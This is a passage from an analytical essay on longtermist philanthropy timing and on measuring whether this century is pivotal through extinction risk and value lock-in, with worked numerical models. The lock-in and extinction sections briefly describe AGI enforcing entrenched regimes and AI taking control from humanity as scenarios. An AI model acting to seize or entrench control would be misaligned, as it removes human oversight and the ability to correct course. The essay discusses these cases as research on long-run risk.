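Even if this period is decisive, it may last long enough to make saving worthwhile. Parfit thought that the next few centuries would determine humanity's future. Trammell replied that if influence stayed high for the next 400 years, he would still invest, because the money could do far more good in year 350. The case for spending now holds only if the next decade or so is much more influential than the rest of that period. *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history* (Trammell 2020) therefore describes the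 hinge as a time with high-impact opportunities "which will soon vanish".

An approaching pivotal period isn't always a reason to spend money before it begins, either. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Tom Davidson explore the case for saving most philanthropic money for a possible period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. One reason is that investments might first grow 10 to 100 times in value. They also discuss reasons for doubt, including the danger that new donors will crowd out the saved money, and they consider the argument much weaker for small donors.

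### Where spending ends and investment begins

Influentialness excludes investment, so it is only as clear as the line between investing and spending. Mogensen argues that MacAskill never draws this line properly, and that his conclusions depend on where it falls. The claim that people today are more influential than all those who shaped the world before them is surprising, because causes come before their effects. Mogensen's explanation is that past people achieved much of what they did by affecting the opportunities, abilities and goals of people alive now. If that counts as investment, it adds nothing to their influentialness.

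MacAskill counts both saving money and using time to increase the number of impartial altruists as investment. But he suggests that people in 1600 may have had one good opportunity to affect the long-run future, which was to shape lasting values, for example through religious institutions. So changing values seems to count as direct spending, while recruiting altruists counts as investment. Mogensen admits that this isn't strictly a contradiction, because people can change values without making anyone an impartial altruist, as when they persuade a society to give up judicial torture. But he doubts there is a good reason to draw the line there. He also asks whether it is direct spending or investment to spend money, instead of time, on recruitment, or to make existing altruists more powerful without adding to their number.

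One repair is to define investment as using resources for results in the distant future. Mogensen shows that this fails for longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most in choosing what to do. Preventing extinction for the sake of future generations would count as investment, as would almost everything else longtermists want to do, so the question of whether to invest or spend would be trivial. MacAskill clearly means it to be an open question, since he thinks an unusually influential present could make spending the better choice.

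A more promising fix is to ask how much of an action's benefit would remain if it left later altruists nothing extra to spend. Saving money would then do no good, so it is pure investment. A treaty that bans a dangerous weapon would still do nearly as much good, so it is direct work, however long its effects last. Many actions would be a mix of the two. A safety researcher might make a machine less dangerous and also attract donors to the field, and we could count those benefits separately.

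This test works for most of Mogensen's examples, but it depends on what counts as a resource. If knowledge counts, a scientist in 1600 was mostly investing, because the main benefit of the work was to make later people more capable. If only money and labour count, the same scientist was doing direct work with enormous consequences. A comparison between 1600 and today could therefore favour either period, so anyone making it should say which definition they are using.

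Mogensen's other objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the definition. One time could be more influential than another because direct spending does more good then, or because direct spending beats investment by more. These can give opposite answers, as some invented figures show:

| Time | Good from spending a unit directly | Good from investing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
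| Today | 10 | 12 | −2 |

Today is more influential than 1600 on the first reading but less influential on the second. Only the second reading shows what people should do, which is to spend in 1600 and invest today. MacAskill argues that influence has grown throughout history and will probably keep growing, so altruists should save. Mogensen thinks this argument relies on the first reading, because MacAskill doesn't compare spending with investment in each past period. If the good from investing had risen as fast as the good from spending, the historical trend would be no reason to save.

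The difference is the right figure for someone deciding what to do with their money. It is a poor measure of how much good people can do, because a time with excellent opportunities gets a negative score if saving is slightly better. Leverage avoids some of the difficulty if we state both when the effort takes place and which period's chances it improves. Building shelters in the first century to protect people in the second has a definite effect on V, whether or not we call it an investment.

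### When pivotality is evidence of leverage

A period that resolves a lot of variance must have a large stake. Since p(1 − p) can't exceed a quarter, the stake on arrival is at least twice the square root of the variance resolved. The third century resolves 0.09 on arrival, which is enough to show that its stake is at least 0.6. Its actual stake is 1. The variance resolved therefore gives a minimum for the stake, which is one of the two factors in leverage, but doesn't show how far effort can shift the odds. A period can also have an enormous stake and resolve almost no variance.

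Pivotality can also indicate how much room there is for improvement. We can rewrite the formula for variance as

p(1 − p) × w² = [(1 − p) × w] × [p × w].

The first bracket is how much expected V would rise if people removed all of the period's danger. When extinction is the only danger and has a value of 0, the second bracket is expected V at the start of the period. Dividing the variance the period resolves by this second bracket therefore gives the gain from removing all the danger, which is 0.045 in the first century, 0.2025 / 0.45 = 0.45 in the second and 0.1 in the third. If several periods begin with similar expected V, removing all the danger would add the most in the one that resolves the most variance.

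That rule can fail badly when disaster is almost certain. A century with a 1 per cent chance of survival resolves as much variance when it arrives as one with a 99 per cent chance, if their stakes are equal. Removing all the danger would raise the chance of survival by 99 percentage points in the first case and by 1 in the second. People who looked only for uncertainty would overlook an expected catastrophe that might still be preventable.

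Pivotality and leverage are most closely linked when a unit of effort raises the odds of success by the same small proportion in every period. Leverage is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p) × w, which is the variance resolved on arrival divided by the stake. Among periods with equal stakes, effort therefore achieves the most in the most pivotal one. Without better information about how effort works, this assumption is a reasonable first guess for struggles that people can influence from both sides, such as elections or negotiations.

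Toby Ord used a similar inference in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He wrote that if we knew humanity would end in the next century, it would no longer be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential. He added that, technically, this would still depend on whether people could influence the event. They probably could influence a war or an engineered disease, but the inference would fail for a natural disaster that nobody can prevent, however much variance it resolved.

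## Testing a claim that this century is pivotal

People who call this century pivotal usually rely on either the Time of Perils view, which is about extinction, or the Value Lock-In view. We can draw a tree for each view. In both, this century's share of the variance depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

### Extinction over ten centuries

Let V be 1 if humanity survives this century and the next nine, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is one in six. Toby Ord gave that figure in 2020 for an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which also includes disasters that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

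If each of the nine later centuries has a risk of only 0.1 per cent, people who get through this one have a 0.991 chance of surviving the rest. The running forecast starts at 5/6 × 0.991 = 0.826 and moves to either 0.991 or 0. This century therefore resolves

5/6 × 1/6 × 0.991² = 0.136

out of a total variance of 0.826 × 0.174 = 0.144, which is about 95 per cent. Each later century resolves about 0.6 per cent.

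If the later centuries are instead as dangerous as this one, the chance of surviving all nine drops to 0.194. Although nothing about this century has changed from the previous case, it now resolves 0.0052 out of 0.135, or about 4 per cent. The tenth century resolves 20 per cent.

If r is this century's risk and L is the chance of surviving all the later ones, this century's share is

rL / (1 − (1 − r)L).

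| Risk in each later century | Chance of surviving all nine | This century's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.991 | 94.9% |
| 1% | 0.914 | 63.8% |
| 1.7% | 0.857 | 50.0% |
| 5% | 0.630 | 22.1% |
| 9.5% | 0.406 | 10.2% |
| 16.7% | 0.194 | 3.9% |

If the risk this century is one in six, the century resolves more than half of the variance only if its survivors have a better than six in seven chance of surviving everything that follows. This condition is harder to meet the longer the future is. With a later risk of 0.1 per cent per century, this century's share of the variance is 95 per cent over ten centuries, 62 per cent over a hundred and 9 per cent over a thousand. This century stays pivotal over a very long future only if later risks keep falling towards zero.

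The 9.5 per cent row comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year as a reason to discount the future. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, that rate implies barely a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than one in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Our century accounts for 95 per cent of the variance if the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, but 10 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent per year.

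This century's share is 95 per cent under the safe forecast and 4 per cent under the dangerous one, but someone who can't decide between the forecasts shouldn't average the two shares. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or one in six per century. If events after this century determine which risk it is, this century's share is 20 per cent, far below the average of about 50. If this century determines it, perhaps because people either do or don't build institutions that can control dangerous technology, its share is 72 per cent. A century can therefore be pivotal because it affects the risks in later centuries, as well as because of the risks during it.

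Recent forecasts are more useful for estimating risk this century than in later centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. If progress is slow, the figure for AI is 2 per cent.

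A catastrophe of that size could leave billions of survivors, so 15 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the risk of sudden extinction than an estimate of it. If one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone (an invented fraction), this century's risk would be 1.5 per cent. With later risks of 0.1 per cent per century, this century would still resolve 62 per cent of the variance over ten centuries. The total variance would be only 0.023, about a sixth of what it was with a risk of one in six. This century would therefore be the most pivotal of the ten even though humanity was very likely to survive all of them.

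### Lock-in at even odds

For the second claim, let V be 1 if the long-run future turns out good and 0 if it turns out bad. Some event will eventually lock in one of these outcomes. It happens this century with probability q and otherwise in a later century, and the two outcomes are equally likely whenever it happens.

The running forecast starts at 0.5. With probability q, a lock-in this century moves it to 1 or 0, a squared change of 0.25. Otherwise it stays at 0.5. This century therefore resolves q × 0.25 out of a total of 0.25, so its share is q. That share doesn't depend on how many centuries follow or how the remaining probability is spread among them. In this respect, a claim based on lock-in needs less information about the distant future than one based on extinction.

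The result depends on equal odds, though, and an early lock-in might well go worse than a late one. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi suggest ways to postpone irreversible decisions, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and international limits on AI development that would give people more time to deliberate. Those proposals make most sense if delay improves the odds. With q at one third, the possibilities include these:

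| Chance of a good result if early | Chance of a good result if late | This century's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 30.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 55.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

Worse early odds can move the share in either direction. In the second row, the result of an early lock-in is fairly predictable, so the lock-in resolves less uncertainty. In the fourth row, the forecast starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.8 if the century passes without a lock-in. That rise accounts for a fifth of the variance the century resolves, even though nothing has been fixed. In the last row, the outcome depends entirely on whether humanity avoids an early lock-in, so this century resolves all the variance however small q is. In general, the share is larger than q when the overall chance of a good result is closer to one half than the chance after a late lock-in is.

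### Where an estimate of q could come from

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) contains the closest thing to a published estimate of how pivotal this century is. In a single sentence, MacAskill writes that he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall "by about a third this century", mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humanity. He offers this as his own view and doesn't derive it. In the even-odds model, it corresponds to a q of one third.

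MacAskill takes his preferred definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. This is close to resolved variance, but it applies to one feature at a time, regardless of how much that feature matters. Under this definition, a locked-in world can also keep changing, as long as its eventual character is predictable.

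The essay describes two groups of mechanisms, the first of which would give people more control over the future. Most mechanisms in this group depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in several places. Officials could then reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from their purpose.

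Other technologies could remove the usual reasons values change. Rulers who never aged could stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A regime that could design its citizens' preferences would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. People who could edit their own minds might make themselves permanently certain of a religion or an ideology.

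The second group would remove the shocks that have overthrown past regimes. A society that had already invented nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions. It could also predict and manage almost any environmental danger, which is also a reason to expect low extinction risks in later centuries. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, borders could freeze if defence became much easier than attack. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks defence is more likely than not to have this advantage between star systems, so whoever claimed them first might keep them. He argues that an attacker would have to cross light years of space in full view of a defender, who could surround the system with dust.

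Lock-in might also begin before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The probabilities MacAskill quotes are mostly for AGI. In August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. In a forum summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?*, he gives more than a one in three chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, begins within ten years. If lock-in requires AGI, and AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving this century, then for q to be one third, its arrival must have about a 37 per cent chance of leading to lock-in this century. MacAskill thinks people would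 probably try to bring about lock-in, since rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves.

By January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi considered lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. That gives only a weak lower limit on q, because someone who puts extinction at 1 per cent could agree while also putting q at 1 per cent. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This isn't an estimate of q, since such governments could later fall. It is more relevant to whether an early lock-in would go badly.

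### Do the effects wash out?

The usual objection is that nothing done this century, apart from preventing extinction, will predictably affect the very distant future. Empires and religions have come and gone, so anything people establish today will eventually disappear too.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves wildly before it settles in one slot. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values and faced unforeseen shocks, and the mechanisms above could remove all three limits.

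MacAskill also argues that extinction is less of a special case than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction therefore has to compare human civilisation with its possible replacements. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation too, so calling a takeover bad means judging the quality of the distant future. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

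The reply is a convincing argument that lock-in is possible, but it doesn't establish how long lock-in would last. Readers of the forum summary objected that editing minds and designing new beings would speed up change, and that adaptable societies would defeat locked-in ones. They also argued that settlements light years apart couldn't stay in close enough contact to remain alike. The objection about competition is much weaker if star systems are easy to defend, but that wouldn't weaken the objection about distance.

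A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, doubted that an AGI's values would stay fixed. New evidence could change what its concepts mean, and therefore its goals. Rational agents also sometimes have reasons to act at random, which would give a locked-in world repeated chances to leave that state. Reloading the original AGI would catch some of this drift, but the original would still have to apply its old concepts to a world its makers never imagined.

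We can add escape to the even-odds model. Suppose a lock-in this century later comes undone with probability e, after which a new one settles the outcome at even odds. The first lock-in then moves the forecast by only (1 − e)/2, and this century's share is

q × (1 − e)².

With q at one third and an even chance of escaping lock-in, the share falls from 33 to 8 per cent. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapse per century has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries, which would lower the share to 4.5 per cent. MacAskill's figure of a third therefore requires either extremely durable lock-ins or a q well above one third.

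### How much the surviving futures differ

If V measures how good the future is as well as whether there is one, extinction and lock-in each account for part of its variance, and a larger share for one leaves less for the other. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, where surviving means avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment. He expects the future, if humanity survives, to be worth less than 10 per cent of the best that people could feasibly achieve. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, and the best feasible future is worth 1, then finding out whether humanity survives this century resolves a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016. Its share of the total variance depends on how widely the surviving futures vary in value.

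| Value of the future if humanity survives | Variance due to survival | Variance due to quality | Survival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.0016 | 0.0080 | 16.7% |
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0720 | 2.2% |

If the futures in which humanity survives differ even modestly in value, whether humanity survives accounts for only a minor part of the total variance. This supports MacAskill's view that most of the variance resolved this century will come from other sources. In the last row, this century would resolve a third of all the variance if it had about a 32 per cent chance of fixing the quality of the future, given that humanity survives. MacAskill suggests that replacement civilisations might reduce what is at stake in extinction by 75 per cent. The variance due to survival would then fall to a sixteenth of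 its previous value, because it is proportional to the square of the stake.

The opposing view comes from Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which says that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy, each implying a different distribution for V.

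According to the first argument, any reasonably good civilisation will gradually improve until it is close to ideal. Most futures in which civilisation survives would then be nearly as good as possible, so learning whether it survives would resolve nearly all the long-run uncertainty. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps to avoid ever finding out.

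The second argument assumes a low upper limit on value, so that most surviving futures come close to it. But a limit on how bad things can get is much less plausible. MacAskill and Assadi note that people could fill roughly 10²² star systems with suffering. If the worst future is 10²² times as far below zero as the best is above it, even a one in 10⁴⁴ chance of that future would add more variance than any yes-or-no question about survival. Pivotality would then depend almost entirely on which century could lead to such a future.

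The third argument is that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as valuable as nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. If it is true, V looks like the last row of the table, where every future is worth 0 or 1 and survival still resolves only 2 per cent of the variance. So Dichotomy makes extinction the main issue only if most of the futures in which we survive also fall in the valuable group.

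*Against Maxipok* argues against Dichotomy mainly on the grounds that different groups may divide up the universe. If some use their share well and others don't, V could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on who controls how much. The commenter on the paper pointed out that division among a vast number of groups would have the opposite effect, because good and bad territories would average out. Suppose humanity has a five in six chance of surviving until space is divided, and each group's territory then has an independent, even chance of being worth 1 or 0. With one group, survival resolves 14 per cent of the variance in average value. With a hundred, it resolves 94 per cent. This objection is strong if the groups are independent, but much weaker if they all take their values from the same few governments or AI systems on Earth.

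Another commenter there proposed a milder version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of those futures' value and so count as existential catastrophes. That would preserve much of Bostrom's rule, but it makes no difference to pivotality, because a century that may lock in a nearly worthless future resolves the same variance whether or not that outcome is classed as an existential catastrophe.

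### Does less variance mean a better future?

The most important criticism of MacAskill's essay is that the narrowing of possible futures he estimates might barely change the expected value of the future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have very persistent effects but finds no evidence that those effects are predictably good or bad. Immortality, for example, could entrench tyrants or give people time to become wise.

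Variance and expected value are more closely connected than this suggests. For the variance of V to fall by a third on average, the running forecast must typically change by about 58 per cent of V's standard deviation (the square root of its variance), where the typical change is the square root of the average squared change. Choosing among equally good futures resolves no variance in V. So MacAskill's estimate already assumes that the possible lock-ins differ a great deal in value, and it is fair for critics to ask him to support that assumption.

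The criticism applies more strongly to leverage, because judging leverage also requires some idea of which actions would help. The critic gives the example of a space treaty signed now, which might do harm if much more capable AI could later have helped write a better one.

### Checks on any such claim

A claim that this century is pivotal should pass five checks.

- The claim states the outcome scale. In the ten-century example, counting the number of centuries humanity survives, instead of whether it survives all ten, raises this century's share from 4 to 28 per cent when every century has a risk of one in six.
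- It includes a model of later periods. An estimate of this century's risk isn't enough, and MacAskill's third leaves two thirds of the variance for later events that he would need to describe.
- The shares add up to one. Nobody can credit this century with 95 per cent of the variance because of extinction and another third because of lock-in. Those figures come from different definitions of V.
- The result survives other reasonable scales and period lengths. With later risks of 0.1 per cent, counting centuries gives this one 98 per cent instead of 95. If its risk is spread evenly, its two halves resolve 45 and 50 per cent, against about 0.3 per cent for any later half-century. That verdict is robust to both changes, but as the future lengthens to a thousand centuries it fails.
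- Nobody draws a conclusion about leverage from variance alone. This century's share is about 25 times as large when later centuries are safe as when they are as dangerous as this one, but a percentage point of added safety now is worth only about five times as much.
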